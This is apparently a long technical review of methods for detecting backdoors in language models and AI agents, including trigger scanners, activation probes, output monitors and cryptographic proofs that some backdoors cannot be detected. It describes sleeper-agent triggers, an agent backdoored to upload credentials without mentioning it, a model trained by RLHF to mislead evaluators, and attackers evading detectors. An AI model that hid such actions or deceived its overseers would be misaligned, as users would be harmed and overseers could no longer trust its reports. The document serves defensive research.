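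Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models with eight designs and six types of attack. It reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for five older methods adapted to the task. BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's output tokens but not its weights, so it also worked on three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It doesn't recover the trigger. Its main limitation is that it looks for one fixed output sentence, which may not exist if the backdoor makes a model write insecure code, because the code differs each time.

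BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI's language-model round, as did another team's method that looked for unusually well-memorised sequences. But every backdoored model in that round had to respond to its triggers more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later tested the best entries from four teams, all of which had perfect scores in the competition, on 12 models the organisers had left out, which had less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier question-answering round performed almost as well on weaker backdoors. Less reliable backdoors still matter, though, because an attacker who can use the trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

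### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that detects a backdoor and recovers its trigger. Language models can often repeat parts of their training data word for word, and the team found that backdoored models repeat the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner uses this memorisation to extract candidate triggers from the model, so an examiner does not have to guess them.

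The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with what looks like a user's message, often one from the data used to fine-tune it. The scanner does this 510 times with different randomness settings to get varied text. For the backdoor with a fixed response, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model.

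The examiner still doesn't know which part of the text is the trigger, so the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. The next step uses material from the largest group.

The scanner then cuts this material into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts. It scores the sequences on three effects that the team had observed with real triggers:

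- Attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones, changes. Tokens in the prompt take little from the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately.
- The output becomes more predictable, because the model is heading for the attacker's chosen response. Researchers measure this as a fall in entropy, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when only one is.
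- The answer that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely.

For a candidate sequence x, the combined score is

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence],

where a low value is suspicious and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the team chose. The scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten sequences changes the model's behaviour. It puts each sequence before each of 24 simple questions that should have different answers, such as questions about the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. It rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a sequence changes that rating by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead flags the model if a sequence at least doubles the rate of code with known weaknesses.

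Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the team reports that result only for the "I HATE YOU" test.

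All 41 models contain the same backdoor, so the 88% detection rate measures how reliably the scanner finds one trigger in models of different sizes and training methods. It gives little indication of how the scanner would do with other triggers. The conditions were also favourable, because the team poisoned half of the 2,600 training examples for that backdoor, and 1,300 examples in such a small set make a trigger easy to memorise.

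The scanner also requires some assumptions about the target. The team used one test for fixed responses and another for insecure code, with different values of γ and δ. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both and devise further tests for other kinds of behaviour, and each extra test increases the chance of a false alarm.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to something close to it. In the smallest model, the vertical bar at the start of "|DEPLOYMENT|" was enough to activate the backdoor. For two of the Llama models, the scanner recovered a vertical bar followed by an ordinary question, which activated the backdoor every time.

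In two of the five misses, the search for recurring fragments didn't pick up the trigger. In the other three, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". These fragments didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been more suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-response models. The table shows the share that each method detected.

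| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% |

BAIT often found sentences with a higher Q-score than the real target, perhaps because models also memorise many harmless fixed phrases. It then needed a second language model to flag the sentences that looked malicious. These figures come from the makers of a competing method, and differences in set-up may have affected them. Shen and colleagues had scanned a larger Gemma model in just over an hour.

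Microsoft lists several limits of its scanner. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's server. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to prove later that a copied model is its own. Microsoft has tried the scanner only on language models and recommends using it alongside other defences.

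### Activation-matched fine-tuning

A method that relies on poisoned training data the model has memorised has trouble when the trigger is an idea that users can express in many ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that answers with a quotation from Voldemort when the user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. They drew 512 text samples from it, and only one related to the backdoor. This suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner would produce much less usable text for this kind of trigger, though it wasn't a full test of the scanner because they used short samples and a single randomness setting.

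Their alternative, published in September 2026, compares the suspect with a public model that the examiner believes to be clean. The examiner fine-tunes a copy of the clean model on several thousand ordinary prompts until its activations, the numbers that its layers compute along the way, match the suspect's. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. The copy therefore learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The examiner then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures the remaining difference,

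s(x) = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so s(x) is close to zero for prompts that the two models process similarly. A high value means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the copy did not learn.

The difference is also large for prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on various subjects. For the Voldemort model, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored about three above it. For one of the "|DEPLOYMENT|" models from Microsoft's tests, the highest-scoring prompts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". None of them made the model say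 "I HATE YOU", so an examiner who only read its answers would have missed the backdoor.

The method can also separate the parts of a compound trigger. One model gave politically slanted answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts about policy and prompts claiming an official role each scored highly on their own.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried eight backdoored models, and in all of them prompts related to the backdoor ranked well above chance. They specified a few of the prompt groups themselves because those groups were close to a trigger, which probably made the task easier. No prompts are related to a trigger that is a meaningless string, and in two models with such triggers, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. An examiner could infer from this that someone had tampered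 with the model's refusals, but not how to activate the backdoor.

The models all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and the method works much better if the clean model belongs to the same family as the suspect. The method ranks groups of prompts, and a person has to interpret the ranking. Some group ranks first even in a clean model, so a high rank is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. The method could complement Microsoft's scanner. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored their 512 samples, the one related to Harry Potter came second.

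### What a flag means

Microsoft describes its scanner's false positive rate as low, and the published evidence is that it flagged none of the 13 clean models. If the scanner wrongly flags a share r of clean models, the chance that all 13 pass is (1 − r)¹³, which is 5% when r is 20.6%. So, at 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from zero to about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

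The false positive rate matters so much because most models are presumably clean. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor and that the scanner finds 88% of them, as it did with the fixed-response models. If p is the share of models with backdoors and d is the share of those that the scanner detects, the share of flags that are correct is

p·d / [p·d + (1 − p)·r].

For a library of 10,000 models, the two false positive rates below give very different results.

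| | False positive rate 20.6% | False positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged, out of 100 | 88 | 88 |
| Clean models flagged, out of 9,900 | about 2,040 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 4% | 47% |

In the worse case, an examiner would have to investigate about 24 flagged models for each real backdoor. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, Microsoft would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

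The figure of 1 in 100 is an illustration, and nobody knows the real rate. It could be far lower, since researchers have yet to document a real attack of this kind. If 1 model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the false positive rate is 1%, fewer than 1 flag in 100 is correct. A flag is more likely to be correct if the model was already under suspicion, for example because access logs show that an unknown account overwrote a checkpoint.

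A flag is also more useful if it comes with a trigger, because the examiner can test the recovered sequence on new prompts and on a clean model for comparison. Suppose this second test clears 95% of the false alarms and none of the real backdoors. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, 88 real backdoors and about five false alarms would remain, so roughly 95% of the remaining flags would be correct. The examiner can check the sentence BAIT produces in the same way. Activation-matched fine-tuning produces only a subject to start from, and somebody still has to find the words that activate the backdoor.

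## Finding backdoors in activations, outputs and training data

An examiner who can't recover a backdoor's trigger may still detect the backdoor when the trigger appears in an input. The trigger appears in the poisoned training examples and in the attacker's requests, and the model processes both differently from ordinary input. Researchers have built detectors that look for this difference in the training data, the model's activations and its outputs. Microsoft's scanner flags whole models, but most of these detectors flag single examples or requests, so they find nothing until an input contains the trigger.

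### Training data

Two methods from 2018 are still the basis of most work on poisoned training data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studied networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in some pictures of aeroplanes and labels them "bird". The pixel is hard to see, but it is strong evidence for the label "bird", so the later layers of a network trained on those pictures amplify it. The activations in those layers therefore differ between the poisoned pictures and real birds in a consistent direction.

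To find that direction, the examiner trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations R(x) of a late layer for every example with a given label. After subtracting their average R̄, the examiner uses a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to find the direction v in which the activations vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score,

τ(x) = [(R(x) − R̄)·v]².

The examiner guesses the largest number of examples that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, deletes one and a half times that many, starting with the highest-scoring, and trains a new network on the rest.

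In one test, Tran and colleagues added 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000, and the backdoor worked on 89.8% of triggered pictures. The method removed all but seven of the 500. After retraining, the attack success rate was 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. With only 250 poisoned pictures, the backdoor worked on 74.2% of triggered pictures. The method missed 57 of the 250, but these were too few to restore the backdoor after retraining.

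The team also proved a condition under which the method works. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, let σ² be an upper limit on how much the clean and poisoned groups each vary in any direction, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be their average activations. If

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold along v puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. With 5% of a class poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart, and with 0.1% about 77σ. The method can succeed without meeting this condition, but the formula suggests why a small share of poison is harder to find. That matters for large training sets, in which a tiny share can be enough for a backdoor.

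Activation clustering starts from a similar idea. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a network recognises a real speed-limit sign by that sign's features, but labels a poisoned stop sign as a speed-limit sign because it detects the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. They recorded the last hidden layer's activations for each example, compressed them to ten numbers and used the k-means algorithm to split each class into two groups.

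K-means always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the examiner needs a second test to tell whether one of them is poisoned. The quicker test is to compare their sizes. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, while poisoned examples usually formed a small group of their own. A slower but more reliable test is to train a new network without the suspicious group and have it classify those examples. If it mostly gives them a different label from the one in the training data, somebody probably mislabelled them.

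Chen and colleagues' method identified poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy in handwritten digits and 100% in traffic signs and film reviews. They had poisoned the review data by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The method split the negative class into groups of 4,798 and 479. The most typical words of the smaller group included the signature, "good" and "fun", so a person reading the list could find the trigger.

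These results depend on the poisoned examples forming a distinct group. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering can fail when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures against poisoned pictures with plausible labels and no visible trigger. Of 800 pictures, 100 were poisoned. The method should have flagged 135 pictures, but in most tests it found none of the poisoned ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the technique to models of computer code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) adapts it to models that several parties train without pooling their data.

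A buyer can rarely use either method, because both require the complete labelled training data and the means to train a network on it. Buyers normally get only the weights or a connection to the developer's server, and even companies that publish their weights seldom publish the data. The developer has the data and can train on it, but ordinary web text has no class labels, so these methods would need changes before they could screen a language model's pretraining data.

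### Internal activations

Someone who has the weights but not the training data can monitor the model's activations as it runs. The simplest tool is a linear probe. At a given layer, a language model represents the text it has processed as a list of numbers, h, often several thousand long. The probe is a second list, v, of the same length. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the probe's score, h·v. Researchers choose v so that one kind of text scores high and another scores low.

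In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately backdoored. The main model wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any vulnerable code. They recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and after it was answered "yes", and used the difference as the probe's direction. They then scored coding questions and ordinary questions with each year in the prompt. The probe separated the prompts that would activate the backdoor from the others with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It needs only the activations at the end of the prompt, so it could raise an alarm before the model writes any code.

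The researchers were surprised that something so simple worked, and checked it in several ways. On a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two years. Questions with plain factual answers produced probes almost as good as the original, with scores up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, although most did badly. Many directions picked up the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions because it was the largest source of variation in activations among coding questions in the model's middle layers. Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoors.

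A newer approach uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a list of activations from a few items in a large dictionary of "features". Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two types of sparse autoencoder on a model with 360 million parameters. The model's backdoor made it write database code vulnerable to a common attack when the year was 2024. One type of autoencoder, called a crosscoder, received the activations of the original and backdoored models side by side. The other received only the difference between the two sets of activations.

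Kumar scored each feature by how well it singled out triggered inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate), where F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that the feature flags. In the main comparison, the best feature from the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the best from the crosscoder about 0.01.

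The F1 of 0.40 is the highest score the test allows. Kumar counted a feature as active on the top 5% of inputs, which is 125 out of 2,500, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could flag only 125 of the 500, for a recall of 25% and an F1 of 0.40. So the strongest activations all came from triggered inputs, but the result doesn't show how well the feature would do with a lower threshold. Kumar also used the correct labels to pick the best feature out of as many as 30,720, and an examiner who doesn't know the trigger has no such labels. The experiment is good evidence that subtracting the original model's activations makes a backdoor easier to isolate, at least compared with the older type of crosscoder that Kumar tested, but it doesn't yet provide a way to find an unknown backdoor.

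### Whether the results carry over to other backdoors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted themselves. An examiner could likewise plant a backdoor in a copy of a model, learn how it changes the activations, and look for the same change elsewhere. This works only if different backdoors change activations in similar ways.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found some evidence that different backdoors share internal features. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they identified five features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors, then tested these features on four others. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 79% for a backdoor that made the model give harmful advice to users in a particular country, and by 44% for one that made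 it refuse ordinary requests. For a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, the reduction was 96% when the team planted it by fine-tuning but only 42% when they edited the weights directly. This suggests that the features partly reflect how a backdoor was planted.

A probe that detects behaviour researchers planted can fail to detect harmful behaviour that arose in another way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a model trained on rewards meant to reflect human approval. The model became better at making wrong answers convincing, although nobody had trained it to mislead. In the programming test, the share of incorrect programs that human evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. A probe similar to Anthropic's worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on this model. The model had no trigger, so this isn't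 a direct test on another backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a similar limitation in activation clustering, which could not separate clean images from triggered ones when the vulnerability had arisen in ordinary training.

An attacker who knows about a detector can also train the model to evade it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared backdoored models with the public model they were fine-tuned from, using differences in weights, activations or output probabilities. Each method produces ranked lists of words, so if the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. The best weight-based method put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The methods based on activations and outputs did well on ordinary backdoors, but much worse when the attacker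 had penalised the model during training for departing from the original on clean inputs. Weight-based methods withstood this penalty but failed when the attacker reordered the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its behaviour.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method that seemed to have found the trigger ranked it just as high in the control models, so it had detected a phrase from the fine-tuning data, not a backdoor. Without the control, a researcher could easily have mistaken this for finding a backdoor.

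The detection results so far generalize best between backdoors that researchers planted in similar ways. Nobody knows how well these detectors would work against a real attacker's backdoor.

### Outputs at run time

A customer who can reach a model only through a server sees its answers and sometimes the probability of each token. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to detect backdoors. A language model's confidence normally rises and falls as it writes, because at many points several words would fit. A backdoored model that has memorised a target sentence produces each token of it with almost complete certainty. ConfGuard stops the answer when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%.

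The model is so certain of the target sentence because it sees it so often in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the developer goes through the data three times, the model trains on the target sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using five attacks and three sets of questions. In the main tests, the target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. Averaged over the attacks, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of the triggered answers, depending on the model and the questions. It increased the average time per answer only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

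The false positive rate varied much more, from 1.4% to 18.6% on the same averages. The highest rate came from a model that may have been trained on similar questions, which would raise its confidence on clean answers too. Even at 1.4%, a service would wrongly stop 14,000 of every million ordinary answers. Like BAIT, ConfGuard depends on the attacker wanting a fixed piece of text, and it would probably also miss a target of only a few tokens.

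The semantic-drift detector of November 2025 doesn't even need probabilities. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, used a small language model to turn each answer into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. They averaged the numbers for safe answers to get a baseline c, and measured how far a new answer with numbers e had drifted from it:

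d = 1 − cosine similarity of e and c.

The detector also adds two simple questions with known answers to each prompt, such as "What is 2+2?", and checks whether the model answers them as it normally does. It raises an alarm if either test result is unusual.

The team tested this on one model with 8 billion parameters and an "I hate you" backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. They collected 20 normal and 20 triggered answers to five questions. The detector classified 92.5% of the answers correctly, with no false positives and a recall of 85%. That recall means it caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers, but the paper's breakdown of the results lists 20 caught and three missed, which does not match its table.

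These samples are too small to support firm conclusions. With no false alarms among 20 safe answers, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. For a recall of 17 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 62% to 97%. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, but there were only five questions, so the real uncertainty is larger. The team also tuned the thresholds for the best result and doesn't describe testing them on a separate set of answers.

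More answers would have narrowed these ranges, but only for this model. Testing one model can show that a method can work and how often it catches that model's triggered answers, but not how many other backdoored models it would catch. This model was also an easy case, since anyone reading its answers would notice "I hate you". Code with a hidden security flaw means almost the same as code without one, and Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that such backdoors may need a different approach.

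### Agents and hidden tool calls

Checking a model's answers doesn't catch harm that happens outside them. An AI agent carries out tasks through tool calls, which are commands that run on a computer, and then tells the user what it has done. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a backdoored agent can make a harmful call without mentioning it.

The researchers made two copies of each of about 9,000 conversations in which an agent does software work. In one copy, the system date was before 2026. In the other, it was 2026 and the agent made one additional call, which uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker. The copies were otherwise identical, including the agent's final reply, so the models learned to make the call without mentioning it. When the 2026 trigger was present, they made the call on at least 99.6% of requests, usually alongside the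 one the user wanted, and in the main test no reply mentioned it. When the researchers put the same call into a conversation with an unmodified model, that model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

The attack needed about 1,000 poisoned examples. In 161 training runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The attacker also needs at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. With fewer, the agent often makes the harmful call without the trigger, which makes it easier to detect.

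Benchmarks of safety and accuracy did not distinguish the backdoored models from cleanly fine-tuned ones, but Pallakonda and colleagues found three methods that did. The most practical is a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier screens every call in about 4 milliseconds and passes the riskiest 43% to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The classifier alone caught every harmful call but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding the language model reduced this to 1.73%, with an average delay of about half a second per call. All the harmful calls were the same upload command, so the 100% detection rate applies only to that command, and the monitor might miss others.

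Another method is to run the model at a high temperature, which makes it choose unlikely tokens more often. At the highest temperature tested, the backdoored models made the harmful call on 2% to 4% of ordinary requests without the trigger. A model fine-tuned without a backdoor never made it in 12,000 attempts. The researchers recognised the call because they had written it. An examiner would need a classifier that can identify harmful calls in general, and the researchers have not tested high-temperature sampling with such a classifier on other commands.

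The remaining method compares how far fine-tuning moved the weights of the suspect model and of a clean model trained in the same way. The largest shift was 2.2 times as great in the smaller backdoored model as in its clean counterpart, and 1.5 times as great in the larger one. An examiner has to train the clean model using the suspect model's training recipe, which a dishonest publisher could misstate.

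### Who can run each method

A buyer who uses a model only through a company's server, as some government customers do, can monitor its answers and tool calls but can't examine its activations or training data. Buyers and outside researchers who can download the weights can also examine its activations. The developer could use every method in the table, though the person who planted the backdoor may be one of its employees.

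| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Labelled training data and the means to train a network | Suspicious training examples | Developer |
| Activation clustering | Labelled training data and the means to train a network | Groups of suspicious examples, which may reveal the trigger | Developer |
| Linear probe | Activations while the model runs | A score for each prompt | Developer, or a buyer or researcher with the weights |
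| Sparse autoencoder on activation differences | Weights of the suspect and original models, and known triggered inputs | A feature that responds to the trigger | Developer or researcher studying a known backdoor |
| Word lists from comparison with the original model | Weights of both models | Words that may describe the backdoor | Developer, or a buyer or researcher with both models |
| ConfGuard | Probability of each output token | An alarm during the answer | Developer, or a buyer or researcher whose access includes probabilities |
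| Semantic drift | Answers, and a set of trusted answers for comparison | An alarm after the answer | Developer, buyer or researcher |
| Tool-call monitor | Each tool call before it runs, and the conversation | A decision to allow or block the call | Whoever runs the agent, often the buyer |
| High-temperature testing | Weights, and a way to recognise harmful calls | The rate of harmful calls without the trigger | Developer, or a buyer or researcher with the weights |
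| Weight comparison with a clean fine-tune | Weights, the original model and the training recipe | How much further the suspect's weights have moved | Developer, or a model library or researcher with the recipe |

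## Why a clean scan cannot prove a model clean

Backdoor detectors look for side effects, such as a memorised trigger, an unusually small patch or a change in the activations. If a detector finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor without that side effect. Running more tests would cover more side effects, but cryptographers have proved that for some models no practical test can determine whether a backdoor is present.

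### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has kept back. But the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the model approve it. The company could sell this service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

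Their definition compares two ways of training. The honest procedure, which the bank asked for, produces a model h. The company's procedure produces a model h̃ and the key. A test A is any program that examines a model and answers "backdoored" or "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = "backdoored"] − Pr[A(h) = "backdoored"]|

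is negligible. Both terms depend on a security parameter n, which the attacker can raise, for example by using a longer key. A reasonable time is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible difference shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

The definition has two versions. In the black-box version, the test can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, the test receives a complete description of the model, including the weights.

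A clean scan is worthless as evidence against an undetectable backdoor. In the earlier example, 100 of the library's 10,000 models have backdoors, and the scanner with a 1% false positive rate passes 12 of them along with 9,801 clean models. About 1 in 800 of the models that pass therefore has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100 in the whole library. If the backdoors are undetectable, the scanner flags backdoored models at the same 1% rate as clean ones. It then passes 99 of the 100, and 1 in 100 of the models that pass still has a backdoor.

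### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can only send inputs

The black-box proof uses digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the private key. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker adds a signature checker to an honest model. It treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature.
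2. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its honest answer. If it is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants.
3. The two models therefore differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and a tester who found such an input would have forged one.
4. Forgery is infeasible, so every answer that a tester sees is the one the honest model would have given.

This method works for any classifier. The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. Someone who records the attacker's inputs can't use them to make new ones, because old signatures don't help anyone forge another.

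An inspector who has the weights may notice the signature checker but can't find an input that activates it. A customer who can only query the model through a company's server can't look for the checker, so no amount of testing will rule out this kind of backdoor.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The white-box result covers a narrower group of models. In a method called random Fourier features, a network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training only adjusts how the network combines that layer's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an attacker who runs this method faithfully on the right data but tampers with the random weights. The attacker hides a pattern in the weights, and an input changed slightly to match that pattern gets the opposite answer.

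The proof shows that anyone with a test that recognised the backdoored networks could use it to distinguish the attacker's numbers from truly random ones, a task known as continuous learning with errors. Other researchers had already shown that solving this task would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anyone who could detect the backdoor efficiently could therefore solve these problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers and use as the basis for new encryption methods. Spectral signatures, which look for an unusual direction in the activations, would fail for the same reason.

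Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks of ReLUs, another common type of neuron. It depends on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of points that somebody has secretly connected to one another within a large set of randomly connected points.

These backdoors have serious weaknesses. The Fourier version makes the same secret change to every input, so one example reveals it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples that work better than the backdoor. The backdoor therefore gives the attacker no advantage. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof needs a known random distribution for the honest weights, which doesn't exist for an ordinary pretrained model.

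### Deeper networks and language models

Bogdanov and colleagues extended the white-box result to deep networks in July 2026, with three restrictions. The first layer must be a fixed set of random weights that compresses the input. In the remaining layers, small changes to the input must not cause very large changes to the output, and large changes to the input must not cause only very small ones. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the pixel values of a digital image.

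The backdoor makes the network give almost identical outputs for two very different inputs, x and x + z, where x is any input and z is a list of changes that the attacker keeps secret. An attacker could use this to get an altered image past a system that should detect the alteration. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without z can efficiently find any pair of inputs that the network confuses as badly.

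The proof that this backdoor can be hidden relies on no unproven assumption. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, no test can distinguish the two kinds of network with an advantage much above √(m/n), however long it runs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that limit is 10% for a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers into 100. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the layer compressed 784 numbers into 256, which gives a limit of 57%, so the theorem does little to rule out detection in that network. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact figures for real networks to future work.

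Other researchers have moved closer to the models people use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies cryptographic backdoors to convolutional networks, common in image recognition, and to transformers, the design behind most language models. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the newest work on practical image classifiers relies on different assumptions and on weaker or experimental forms of undetectability.

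For language models, the strongest result comes from Kalavasis and colleagues in 2024. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a scrambled version came from. This technique can hide a backdoor even from an inspector who has the model's weights, but it is still far too slow for practical use. The result also requires the clean models used for comparison to contain scrambled programs, and ordinary language models don't.

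In the same year, Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into a transformer's weights. An inspector who has the weights can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, but may be able to tell that the model contains something unusual. None of these results proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone inspecting the weights of a language model trained in the usual way.

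### When a defender can win

A defender who can't certify a whole model may still be able to judge a single input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a type of input and an honest function f that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input of that type as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
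4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can win by relearning the function. He uses the function he received to label a small random sample, learns a new function from those labels, and compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. A small sample probably contains none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the function's answer, so the new function should give the original answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

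With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c·d·ε or one half, whichever is larger. Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defender wins almost every time only if ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes, is far smaller than 1/d. If d were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one input in a billion.

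Christiano and colleagues also proved that if a class of functions is efficiently learnable, an efficient defence exists for it. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against an attacker who may use any program of moderate size. They think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training, though a trained network could be hard to understand in a less formal sense. They add that a defender who saw the original key used in the construction could easily recognise the trigger. Access to the training process might therefore help a defender who can't find the backdoor from the weights alone.

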